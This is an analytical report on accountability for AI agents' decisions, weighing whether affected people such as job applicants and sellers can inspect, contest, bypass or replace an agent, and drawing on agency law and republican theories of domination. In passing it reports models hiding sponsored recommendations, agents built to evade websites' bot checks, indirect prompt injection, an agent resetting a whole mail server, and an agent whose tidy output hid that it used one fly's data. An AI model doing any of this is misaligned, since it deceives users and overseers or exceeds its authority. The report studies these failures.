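# Who has power over an AI agent's decisions: inspection, challenge, bypass and replacement as tests

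## What does an AI agent decide, and whom does it affect?

An AI agent is a software system that runs on an AI model and uses tools to pursue a goal, for instance by sending messages, buying goods or editing records. An employer can use one to process job applications, a shopper can have one find and order shoes, and a company can let one grant or refuse refunds. The people affected by an agent's decisions often did not choose it, do not pay for it and cannot give it instructions. How much control they have over those decisions depends on what they can find out, whom they can complain to, whether they can go elsewhere, and who can remove the agent.

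### From a goal to an action

A language model on its own writes text when someone asks for it, and that person decides what to do with the text. With an agent, Cheong, Hua and colleagues write in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means." The legal scholar Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it break a large goal into small tasks, retrieve what it needs from memory, and use outside tools such as search engines, company databases and payment systems. If someone wanted a holiday abroad, an agent would compare destinations with the budget, draw up an itinerary, book flights and rooms, and arrange the visa.

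Being an agent is a matter of degree. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, summarises a 2025 symposium at Balliol College, Oxford, where speakers placed agents on a spectrum that begins with the thermostat. A system is further along the spectrum the more independently it acts, the larger its effects on the world, the more complicated its goals and the wider its range of tasks. The size of the effects probably matters most to the people affected, so a narrow agent that can close a customer's account deserves more attention than a more capable one that can only draft emails.

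Much of what an agent decides is how to carry out its instructions, because instructions leave gaps. Desai and Riedl (2026) illustrate this in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* with the example of a human assistant. At three in the afternoon, the boss hands over a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then gets on the phone before the assistant can ask anything. FedEx costs $150, UPS $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant picks FedEx, a reasonable choice that the boss never asked for. An AI agent fills similar gaps, and may have to decide which applicants count as experienced or which shops count as reliable.

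A credit-scoring model makes a single prediction. It takes in a loan application and returns one number, perhaps the estimated chance that the borrower will repay. A loan officer or a fixed rule then approves or refuses the loan based on that number. An agent's decision, by contrast, is a chain of steps that ends in an action, and each step uses the results of earlier ones. If an agent misreads a job title early on and drops forty applicants because of it, its later comparison of the remaining candidates may still be flawless, and anyone who checks only that comparison will miss the error.

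The chain also removes the pause between an estimate and the action based on it. A loan officer can hesitate over an odd score, but an agent carries on unless somebody has built in a stop. Some of its actions, such as writing a draft or adding a calendar entry, are easy to reverse. It is harder to recover a payment to a fraudster or a vacancy that someone else has filled. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which an agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. In a passage that Kolt quotes, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 of machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in. Constant human approval would restore the pause, but the speakers whom Simon and colleagues report thought that such a rigid rule often defeats the point of using an agent.

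### What agents do at present

Programming makes up the largest share of measured agent activity. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026, covers millions of interactions with its own products. Software engineering accounted for about half of the tool calls, in which the model operates an outside program, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce accounted for a few percent each. Anthropic later estimated that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Tool calls are a crude measure, though, because an agent may make hundreds of them to fix one bug and only one to refuse a refund.

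The shopping figures from the end of 2026 look more dramatic but need more careful reading. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites grew 91% from the year before. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) explains that Adobe counts shoppers who click on a link in an AI service, and doesn't report what share of all visits they make up; a year earlier the growth had been 670%. These shoppers still did their own buying. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports that automated shopping agents trigger far fewer orders than human buyers do, although Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, counted 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels over the long weekend as in 2025. AI assistants still affect sellers before any agent buys anything, because an assistant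 that names three shops leaves out the rest.

### Two cases and the parties in them

Two invented but ordinary cases help distinguish the roles. In the first, an employer has four hundred applications for one post, and a recruiter tells an agent to find the ten best candidates. The agent turns the advertisement into criteria, reads the CVs, sends questions to some of the applicants, ranks them, invites ten to an interview and rejects most of the others, while a few hear nothing. Similar agents exist, and Kolt lists LinkedIn's hiring assistant among those that larger companies have introduced.

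In the shopping case, a user asks for running shoes under $120 that will arrive by Friday. The agent searches, picks a few shops, compares their prices and delivery, and orders from one. A shop the agent didn't pick for comparison receives no message and may not know it could have made a sale.

| Role | Hiring case | Shopping case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, which supplies the agent or its model | Recruitment-software company | AI company |
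| Deployer, which puts the agent to work | Employer | The AI company itself, or a marketplace that offers the agent to its customers |
| User, who delegates the task | Recruiter | Shopper |
| Counterparty, with whom the agent deals | Applicant who answers its questions | Seller who receives the order |
| Third party outside the dealings | Applicant whom it drops without contact | Seller whom it passes over |

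An affected party is anyone whose situation the decision changes, so affected parties appear in more than one row of the table. The shopper who ends up with bad shoes is both a user and an affected party. The difficult cases are further down the table, where the people affected gave the agent no instructions.

### Whom the agent answers to

The law of agency governs how people act through other people. An agent, in this legal sense, is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The usual American reference is the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which synthesizes the case law.

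An agent owes its duties mainly to the principal. According to Kolt, agents must be loyal, stay within the authority the principal gave them and pass on facts the principal would want to know. They may not take a benefit from the deal for themselves, help the other side or use the principal's confidential information for other purposes. The principal can also issue new instructions and end the relationship, a power that Desai and Riedl consider very important. A third party, which in law means anyone other than the principal and the agent, including counterparties, can do neither.

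Third parties have some protection, because a human agent must deal honestly with them and is personally liable for wrongs such as fraud or negligence. Desai and Riedl explain that an agent who makes a contract while concealing who the principal is, or that there is one, also becomes liable on that contract, so the other party can enforce it against someone it knows. These rules help people who have made a deal or suffered a wrong that the law recognises. A job applicant who hears nothing has no deal to enforce and must rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination in hiring.

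Even these protections need a different legal basis when an AI agent is involved, because the prevailing view is that an AI system is not legally an agent. Under the Restatement, computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but identifies two weaknesses in it. The drafters limited the rule to the technology of their day, and they cited only one article in support and omitted earlier scholars who disagreed. One of them, John Fischer, argued in 1997 that if a principal uses a computer just as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike.

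For current systems the consensus still looks right. Desai and Riedl point out that software cannot consent to the relationship and has no fear of liability, which the law relies on to discipline human agents. Cheong and colleagues add that nobody quite fits the agent's role. One company may train the model and another host it, a developer wraps it in an application, and the user who writes the request sees little of what the others have done. Someone with a complaint therefore has to take it to a provider, a deployer or a user, and may struggle to learn which of them caused the harm.

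Whether an AI agent "works for" its user depends largely on how somebody has configured it, and the configuration can favour someone else. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The agent in the second case may therefore work for the shopper less than she thinks.

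Researchers disagree about whether an agent should serve only its user. Kolt thinks undivided loyalty is too narrow an aim, because an agent that runs an online business with perfect loyalty may still discriminate unfairly on price. He wants agents to promote a wider set of interests, though he leaves open whose. Desai and Riedl object that trying to balance everyone's interests without ranking them can end in paralysis. They put more trust in the way online trade already works. An agent cannot buy blueberries from a shop that will not cooperate, so the seller has some control over the transaction. This is true of sellers who receive an order, but it doesn't help a shop that gets none, and a job applicant who refuses to deal with an employer's agent probably gives up any chance at the job.

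### Four tests, and who is asking

Legal duties are therefore a poor guide to what an affected person can do about a decision, and four tests are more useful. Inspectability is an affected party's ability to learn that an agent has made a decision, whose agent it was, what information it used and what steps it took. Contestability is an affected party's ability to challenge the decision before someone who can change it. Bypassability is an affected party's ability to get the same thing without going through the agent (this differs from the security engineering sense, in which an agent bypasses its own controls). Replaceability is the ability to put another agent, or a person, in the agent's place, and calling an agent replaceable means little unless we know who can replace it.

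Inspection and challenge limit how arbitrarily someone can use power over a person, while bypass and replacement limit how much that person depends on whoever holds the power. People affected by the same agent can have different options. The employer can replace the screening agent with a rival product or give the applications back to its recruiters. The applicant can do neither, and if she uses her own AI tool to polish her CV, the employer's agent still reads the result. The user of a shopping agent can switch to another, perhaps in an afternoon, but the seller has to deal with whichever agents its customers prefer. A recruiter may also be able to inspect a record of the screening agent's steps, while the applicant sees only a two-line rejection.

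Economists use the word contestability in another sense. They call a market contestable when a rival can easily enter it and take customers from the incumbent. Even a lone seller in such a market has reason to keep its prices down, because high prices would draw in a competitor. Market contestability can exist even when no one can contest a particular decision. For example, a dozen vendors may compete to sell screening agents while none of the employers who buy them lets a rejected applicant appeal. Conversely, a vendor without a serious rival might offer every applicant a prompt review by a human recruiter because its customers insist on it.

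Competition among providers doesn't necessarily protect applicants, because employers leave a vendor when its agent decides badly for employers. If the agent turns away good candidates and still delivers ten acceptable ones, the employer may never learn of the mistake and has no reason to switch.

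## When does one party have power over another?

The more a job applicant wants something an employer can give or withhold, the more the employer can ask of her. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a general theory of power on observations like this one in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He rejected ranking people as more or less powerful, because the same person can dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He saw power as a property of a relation, so calling someone powerful means little unless we say over whom. An AI company may have great power over the shops that rely on its shopping agent for customers, but very little over the shoppers who use it.

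### Dependence

Emerson defines power through dependence. A depends on B more heavily the more A wants things that B can provide, and less heavily the more easily A can get them elsewhere. The cost of the alternatives counts too, so a second supplier that charges twice as much reduces A's dependence only a little. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome, and Emerson sets it equal to A's dependence on B:

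Pba = Dab

He gives no formula for dependence itself, only the direction of each factor's effect. He writes that how the two factors combine is a matter for research on particular cases. One of his examples is a builder who needs a loan. The lender's power grows with the builder's desire for the house and shrinks if other lenders have money available.

Dependence usually runs both ways, so there is a second equation, Pab = Dba, for A's power over B. The difference between the two sides' power is the stronger side's power advantage. When their power is equal, neither has an advantage, but both may still have a lot of power, since two people who badly need each other can each make the other do a great deal. The employer with four hundred applications has much more power than any one applicant, because the applicant may need this job, while the employer needs somebody to fill it and has 399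 other people to consider.

Each side's dependence has two factors, so Emerson finds four changes that would make an unequal relation more equal. The weaker party can come to want less of what the stronger party provides, or find another source of it. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one, or lose its own alternatives, as happens when weaker parties form a coalition. A shop that gets most of its orders through one shopping agent could build its own list of customers, or join other shops in refusing the agent's orders until the terms improve.

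Emerson separates these changes from what he calls cost reduction, in which complying becomes less painful for the weaker party. For example, an applicant who learns to write CVs that a screening agent scores highly may well get more interviews, but the employer still has as much power over her as before.

### Power that nobody has to answer for

A patient may depend on a surgeon as completely as a slave depends on an owner. Emerson's equations would give the surgeon and the owner similar amounts of power, even though the surgeon can lose her licence for abusing it and the owner answers to no one. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, call the owner's kind of power domination. *Freedom as Antipower* (Pettit, 1996) defines it as the capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices that another person is in a position to make. An owner who is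 kind, or too lazy to interfere, still has that capacity and so still dominates the slave.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, reaches this view by responding to two rival views. Thomas Hobbes thought that an obstacle makes a person unfree only if it stops her from doing what she wants. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison, and concluded that every option must be open, including those a person does not want. Pettit adds that open options are not enough if someone else can close them at will. People then choose only with that person's permission, even if he never intervenes, and Pettit calls this standby control. He counts penalizing an option or misleading someone about it as interference, as well as removing it, so a shopping agent that conceals a sponsorship interferes with the shopper's choice even though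 she can still buy any shoes she likes.

Berlin's prisoner also shows how Emerson and the republicans differ. If an applicant gives up on the career she wanted, employers in that field lose power over her, as Emerson's theory predicts, but it would be odd to call her freer. So wanting less is not among the four tests, although it reduces dependence as surely as finding another employer does.

Pettit's remedy for domination is to give the people subject to power some control over it. *Exit Left* (Taylor, 2016) retells his example in which I give you the key to my alcohol cupboard and tell you to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. If I ask for it tonight and you refuse, you are interfering with me, but on my instructions. Governments need more elaborate controls. Pettit wants citizens to be able to challenge particular decisions as well as vote, which he calls contestatory democracy,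 as *Digital Domination* (Aytac, 2022) describes. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) lists the conditions under which Pettit would accept an official's discretion. People must be able to contest the decision and punish abuse, they must have reason to trust the official, and the law behind the decision must rest on their equal influence and on reasons that everyone can accept. Someone who loses under those conditions has had bad luck but has not been dominated.

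A powerful party's promise to behave well does not meet these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* reports that republican theorists doubt whether self-regulation by the powerful reduces domination, since a slave owner is still objectionable if he promises to be considerate. By the same reasoning, an employer's published commitment to fair use of AI does not reduce its power over applicants unless someone outside the company can hold it to that commitment.

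Lovett's account in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) fits the four tests best. He holds that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which somebody else has arbitrary power over them. Domination therefore has three conditions, which are dependence, an imbalance of power, and arbitrariness. MacRae argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that the imbalance must be a separate condition, because arbitrary power can exist between equals. For example, two firms that could each ruin the other on a whim have arbitrary power over each other, but it would be strange to say that either dominates the other.

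Republicans also disagree about what makes power arbitrary. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) compares three answers. Lovett thinks power is arbitrary if nothing constrains it. Pettit's early work calls it arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people subject to it, and his later work if those people do not control it. The article defends Pettit's early answer. Suppose an employer announces that its agent will reject anyone with a CV gap of more than six months, and the agent does so. The rule makes the employer's power less arbitrary in Lovett's sense, because applicants know what to expect. But a mother who took a year off had no say in the rule, and nothing obliged the employer to consider her interests when writing it, so Pettit could call the power arbitrary on either of his definitions. An appeal that checks only whether the agent followed the rule would not help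 her.

### What each test acts on

Inspection and challenge make power less arbitrary. If the rejected applicant can learn what criteria the agent used, she can tell whether the employer kept to its own rules. If she can put her case to someone with authority to reverse the rejection, the employer no longer decides "at will". Neither remedy reduces her need for the job, so she could win her appeal and still depend on the employer as much as before.

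Bypass reduces a person's dependence through the second factor in Emerson's definition, the ability to get the same thing elsewhere. An applicant who hands her CV to a manager at a trade fair avoids the screening agent but still depends on the employer, who decides whether to hire her. If another firm offers her a similar job, she depends less on the employer too.

Replacement also acts on dependence, but only for whoever can do the replacing, which in hiring means the employer and not the applicant.

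None of the tests directly changes the imbalance of power between the parties. Emerson defines that imbalance as the difference between how much each party depends on the other, so it narrows when the weaker party finds alternatives or the stronger party loses some. A single applicant can hardly reduce the stronger party's alternatives by herself.

### Is it enough to be able to leave?

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to bad treatment: leaving (exit) and complaining in the hope of changing things (voice). Exit relates to dependence, and voice to arbitrariness. Hirschman found that making it easier to leave has two opposing effects on complaints, so dependence and arbitrariness are not fully separate.

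Easy exit can weaken voice. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education, and can afford it, move their children to private schools, so the state school loses the people most likely to fight for it. But exit can also strengthen voice, because a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. Taylor thinks readers have neglected this second effect. He argues that as leaving becomes easier, the most vulnerable people are at first worse off, because their better-placed allies go. If leaving becomes easy enough that the vulnerable can go too, their position improves and may end up better than it was when no one could leave.

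The same thing could happen to sellers on a marketplace whose shopping agent ranks them unfairly. A famous brand would probably leave first because it can sell from its own site, and the small shops would then lose the one complainant the marketplace had reason to fear. They would recover some influence only if leaving became easy for them too. The division separates the tests by how they work, but a change in one can still help or harm another.

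Taylor concludes from this that the state should mostly help people leave relationships, and only rarely give them rights to be heard inside them. He returns to the alcohol cupboard and imagines many people competing to keep the key. The cupboard's owner would hardly need to give instructions, because careless key-keepers would lose customers. *Market Freedom as Antipower*, his earlier article, likewise treats competitive markets as a protection against arbitrary interference on a par with the rule of law. He distrusts works councils and labour regulators because the people who run them will have discretion they can abuse. A basic income, capital grants and strict antitrust enforcement seem safer to him, although he admits that antitrust officials have discretion too.

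Other republicans think that people need rules and accountability even where they are free to leave. Nien-hê Hsieh, whose argument Taylor reports, points out that changing jobs takes time and risks unemployment and poverty, so workers will put up with a lot before they leave. Hsieh therefore wants them to have a right to contest decisions inside the firm. Taylor replies that policy can reduce these burdens. The disagreement is partly about facts, namely how easy leaving can become and whether public officials would misuse their discretion more than employers misuse theirs.

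By Taylor's own conditions, exit does not protect the rejected applicant. He says exit fully restrains power only if the law permits it, the person has the means to leave, and her leaving hurts the abuser. An employer with four hundred applications will not notice if one applicant withdraws. A shopper who changes agents can meet all three conditions, at least if the provider earns money from her purchases, so Taylor's argument works much better for users than for the people on the other side of their transactions.

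Leaving also does little for someone complaining about a past decision. If a company's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can shop elsewhere next time, but the company still has her money. Taylor could answer that a company afraid of losing customers would not have refused the refund. That holds for a shop with regular customers who talk to one another, but less well for a mattress company that most people buy from only once.

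### Might an automated decision be less arbitrary?

Sparks and Jayaram argue that republicans should often prefer automated decisions to those of public officials, such as police officers who may search anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime. That standard is so vague that courts tend to defer to the officer, which leaves citizens at the mercy of the officer's opinion of them. An automated system has no will to impose. It applies the same rule to everyone, so people can plan around it and don't have to flatter it or worry about its mood.

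One objection is that the system merely carries out the will of whoever installed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then it carries out a general decision made in advance, which is better than a fresh decision about each person who walks by. But they accept that this is not enough to end domination, and give the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. If the bank's officials don't answer to the public, customers can't contest the result and the criteria aren't ones that everybody could accept, the algorithm only encodes the bankers' interests.

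Most of the agents in this discussion look more like the bank's algorithm than like a public service. An employer's screening agent serves the employer, and the applicants had no part in choosing its criteria. An AI agent is also likely to be less consistent than a speed camera, which applies a fixed limit, because the agent fills gaps in its instructions as it goes and may not fill them the same way twice. It therefore has something like the discretion an official used to have, but there is no official to question about it. An applicant who rewrites her CV to suit the software is arguably deferring to it in a way, too.

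Sparks and Jayaram raise a doubt of their own about blame. People can resent an official who treats them badly, and the official may feel it and think again. They can criticise a machine, but their resentment won't make it reconsider, and its designer can often say that he didn't foresee the case. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much this matters, but it affects how appeals should work. They note that an appeal to a human brings back human discretion, and suggest that this may be a reason to automate the appeal as well. Anyone who thinks a decision-maker should have to face the person affected would instead want a human to hear the appeal.

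### Can there be domination without a dominator?

Pettit and Lovett both assume that domination requires someone who dominates. Dorothea Gädeke, whose work Sparks and Jayaram discuss, disagrees, and gives the example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men as easily as women, but he would face effective punishment if he attacked a man. Gädeke argues that the women are dominated because of their lower standing, which they have whether or not a mugger is in the park.

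Lovett responds with the example of a country whose law permits slavery before there are any slaves. People later import slaves, and later still free them. Lovett expects us to agree that domination began when the slaves arrived and ended when they were freed, although the law stayed the same. On this view, the law made domination possible but did not itself dominate anyone. Gwilym David Blunt offers a harder case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. A legislator builds machines to enforce one group's privileges over another, makes them impossible to reprogram, and then dies. The machines are too simple to count as agents in the philosophers' sense, and the privileged group cannot control them. If the subordinate group still suffers domination, the system itself must be responsible.

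Commercial AI agents differ from Blunt's machines in that companies can normally alter or withdraw them. A more realistic difficulty arises when many companies make the same choice. Suppose forty employers in a city license similar screening agents, all of which mark down people who have spent time in prison. Any one employer could drop its agent, but a former prisoner would be little better off, because the other thirty-nine would still turn him away. Lovett could say that the former prisoner faces forty small dominators, but that seems to miss something about his position, and the structural account is more convincing here.

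The four tests can still help him. Bypass fails across the whole city, a sign that the problem is larger than one employer. Inspection could reveal the shared criterion, but challenging a single rejection would barely affect it. He would need a rule that bound all forty employers, so the power to set common rules and defaults should be treated separately from the power of any one company.

The opposite worry is that domination is everywhere, because a strong man can always overpower a weaker one and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to count only what a person could do without risking a penalty. Then a nurse who would lose her job and go to prison for infecting a wound does not dominate her patients, and an employer's power over applicants depends a good deal on whether anyone enforces the discrimination laws.

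### Whose power is it?

If an AI agent is only a tool, any power it seems to have must belong to someone else. Most writers on digital domination accept some version of this view. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, a study of ride-hailing and food delivery, argues that certain algorithms help sustain a system in which a company's owners and managers dominate its workers. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, workers cannot contest the pay the app offers for a task, and the company can influence when they work by raising prices at busy times. Workers who need the income therefore depend on a company whose pay offers they cannot contest.

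Aytac, too, attributes the power to companies, in his case social media firms. They decide what political speech to remove and use ranking systems to determine which of the remaining posts people see. He sees no need for a theory of domination without a dominator, because this power is centralised and corporate bodies control it deliberately. He proposes classifying domination by the choices it affects instead of by who holds the power. A firm that can silence people in political debate dominates them as citizens, so Aytac calls this quasi-public domination even though the firm is private. He adds that such power can weaken the state's ability to protect people, so it would be naive to assume the state will step in.

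Hamilton (2025), in an article also called *Digital Domination*, is less strict about the tool question and attributes power to algorithms as well as to the corporations that develop them. In one of his examples, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements will not spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour although nobody has interfered with him. This seems a rather weak case of domination. The advertisers may be unaccountable, but the man can escape them with a couple of clicks, whereas a driver who wants to escape a ride-hailing app has to find another income.

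Hamilton considers his argument compatible with Sparks and Jayaram's, since they admit that automation can make domination worse and he describes when it does. He disagrees more sharply with the writer Jamie Susskind, who favours national regulation as a remedy. Hamilton thinks this leaves multinational companies too much room to act with impunity.

Scholars also disagree about how much the idea of domination covers. Hamilton includes an algorithm's influence on what people think. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, hold that freedom requires both that nobody dominates a person and that she has adequate autonomy, and that algorithms can threaten either one. This distinction is useful for shopping agents, since a shopper may be able to leave her agent at any moment but never want to because it exploits her weaknesses so well. These works all make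 conceptual arguments, mostly about social media, advertising and gig platforms, so they can help identify domination by AI agents but not establish how common it is.

The tool objection is largely right for the agents that companies now sell, and Pettit's doorkeeper example shows why. Suppose an employer lets its agent reject applicants and never looks at the results. The employer still has standby control, even if it says the agent made the decision, because it could have read the rejections, changed the criteria or switched the agent off. The vendor has a different kind of power. It can change how the agent behaves for every employer that uses it, while the employer decides whether a low score keeps a particular applicant from getting an interview. A practical way to find who holds power over a decision is therefore to ask who could have changed the outcome, and there may be more than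 one such party.

This test still works when nobody intended the result. An agent might treat a gap in a CV as a sign of unreliability, although neither the vendor nor the employer told it to. Blame is then harder to place, for the reasons Sparks and Jayaram give, but the employer can still reverse the rejection. The test would fail to identify who has power only if an agent acted in ways that no person or company could correct or stop. Sparks and Jayaram set aside advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", and such an agent might itself have to count as having power.

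## What can affected people see of an agent's decision?

A rejected job applicant needs to know that there was a decision, and where it came from, before she can ask who could have changed the outcome. A two-line rejection gives her little more than the employer's name. With a full inspection, she would also learn what information and steps led to the decision, and what rule or instruction the agent applied.

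### Was it an agent, and whose?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers have designed some agents to imitate human browsing and get past the checks websites use to keep bots out. The Index's *Further Details* reports that only one of the 30, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify which agent it is dealing with.

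Companies whose agents don't identify themselves to shops argue that the agent acts for its user. That is fair when the agent only reads prices, since people don't have to identify themselves to do that either. The argument is weaker when the agent places orders, because a shop that receives a hundred fraudulent orders needs to know whose agent sent them.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent identifier, a mark attached to an agent's output. It could be a watermark in an image or an extra line in a request to a website. Its designers have to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies the particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. Showing that an agent was involved would be enough for a law that requires bots to disclose themselves, but someone making a complaint needs to know which agent it was. The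 identifier can also link to an agent card, a file that might list the user, the developers, the tools the agent can use, its goals and any earlier incidents.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agent could be linked to the person or company behind it, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The paper uses the term "identity binding" for verifying the identity of that person or company and then tying it to the agent or its actions. The name would not have to be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for a legal claim.

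An identifier works only if the party the agent deals with recognises it, and someone who downloads an agent and runs it on her own computer has no deployer to add one. Identifiers also don't help a shop that the agent never contacted, because they are attached to the agent's output and the shop receives none. That shop could learn that it was excluded only from the company that runs the agent, or perhaps from a researcher who repeats many searches and counts which shops appear.

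### What the agent read and did

The applicant knows what her CV contains, but not whether the agent also searched for her name and found somebody else's criminal record. An activity log could show this if it recorded each use of an outside tool and what the tool returned. It could also reveal a hidden instruction on a web page that had diverted the agent from its task, an attack called indirect prompt injection. In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues describe activity logs as records of an agent's inputs and outputs, which both the deployer and the companies whose tools the agent uses can keep.

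There may be no log, though. Some cloud companies promise business customers not to keep the inputs and outputs of their language models, because the customers want to protect their secrets. Automatic monitoring can still block a forbidden action as it happens without storing anything, but the applicant then has no record from which to reconstruct a decision. Deleting logs after a short time causes a similar problem. Bias in an agent that hires people over several years may become visible only when someone compares results from many companies, so some logs may have to be kept longer than the agents that produced them.

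Where a log exists, reading it can take a lot of work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the raw log was 7,230 words long.

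Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group. Instead, it used the data from a single fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed. The output file was tidy and its values fell within the permitted margin, so the team would have missed the error if they had checked only the result and not how the agent produced it. The lead researcher also described a subtler error. One programming language counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

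A screening agent could read only the first page of each CV and still deliver a good shortlist. An applicant whose best experience was on the second page would have reason to object, but she couldn't see what the agent had read.

Passi and Singh argue that people who supervise agents need four things: knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, the ability to observe its work sufficiently, control over its behaviour, and the chance to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, developers concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Supervisors then risk being blamed for failures they had no real way to notice.

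This evidence comes from one laboratory, where the scientists were testing agents and reviewed most of the work after it was finished, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary users miss such errors. But these scientists had the records and the expertise to interpret them. If they found the review demanding, a complete log would probably be little help to a job applicant.

### The rule behind the decision

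Suppose the log shows that the agent dropped an application because of a gap in the CV. The applicant needs to know whether the recruiter told the agent to do this, because that determines whether her objection is to the employer's policy or to the agent's interpretation of its instructions.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever delegates a task to an agent should first write a "normative agenda" specifying the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a case to a human. An inspector could then compare the agent's conduct with the agenda. In the paper's example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a good reason, perhaps that the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, though, the refusals fall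 disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice.

A student who inspects the decision to refuse her will find nothing wrong with it, because the pattern is visible only to someone who can see many decisions at once. The same is true of a screening agent that marks down mothers. Giving each applicant access to her own file therefore cannot replace an audit of all the files.

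The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people who are subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved." The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. It may be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

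The court also rejected trade secrets as grounds for a blanket refusal. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

By this standard, a 7,230-word log is not an explanation. But it is harder to tell an applicant what would have changed an agent's decision than what would have changed a credit score, because an agent may treat the same CV differently each time. The employer would have to run altered versions of her CV many times to say anything reliable, and it is unclear what the results would prove in a dispute. The regulation also protects only human beings, so a company that sells shoes can't use it to ask why a shopping agent chose a competitor.

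### One record, several readers

The court let an authority see more than the customer could, and a similar division makes sense for agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that one record rarely suits everybody. A developer tracing a fault needs the full sequence of steps and errors. An auditor needs to know which version of the policy applied, what permissions the agent had and who overrode its decisions. A user wants a clear account of the important actions and of what she can still change. An outsider may need to know only what action affected her, under what authority it was taken, which organisation is responsible and how to get the action corrected. In the hiring case, the developer's view could expose the CVs of the other 399 applicants, so it would be wrong to give it to the applicant even if she could understand it.

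Shi and DiFranzo propose linking these views with an action identifier, a reference number for a single act. Because every view comes from the same record, the explanation the applicant receives can't contradict what an engineer would find. She could also quote the number in a complaint without access to the employer's software.

Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposal would grade access in a similar way. Some readers would see only totals, others would see records without names, and anyone who wanted identifiable records might have to show a compelling need. Chan and colleagues worry about surveillance, since the log of an agent that handles someone's shopping, messages and appointments records much of that person's life. Making logs more useful to people with complaints also makes them more useful to a government or company that wants to watch its citizens or customers.

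### What outsiders can find in public

Shi and DiFranzo also audited how much of an agent's conduct outsiders could follow from published material. They collected 63 documents, which they call artifacts. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They checked each document for the functions below and counted a function as clearly visible only if the document gave explicit evidence of it and enough detail to recognise its role.

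| Function | Meaning | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation | The tools and systems through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring traces | A history of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint placement | A pause or review before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Validator independence | A check that is separate from the agent that acted | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
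| Recovery | A way to undo or compensate for the effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | A way for a person to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three of the rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one of the documents.)

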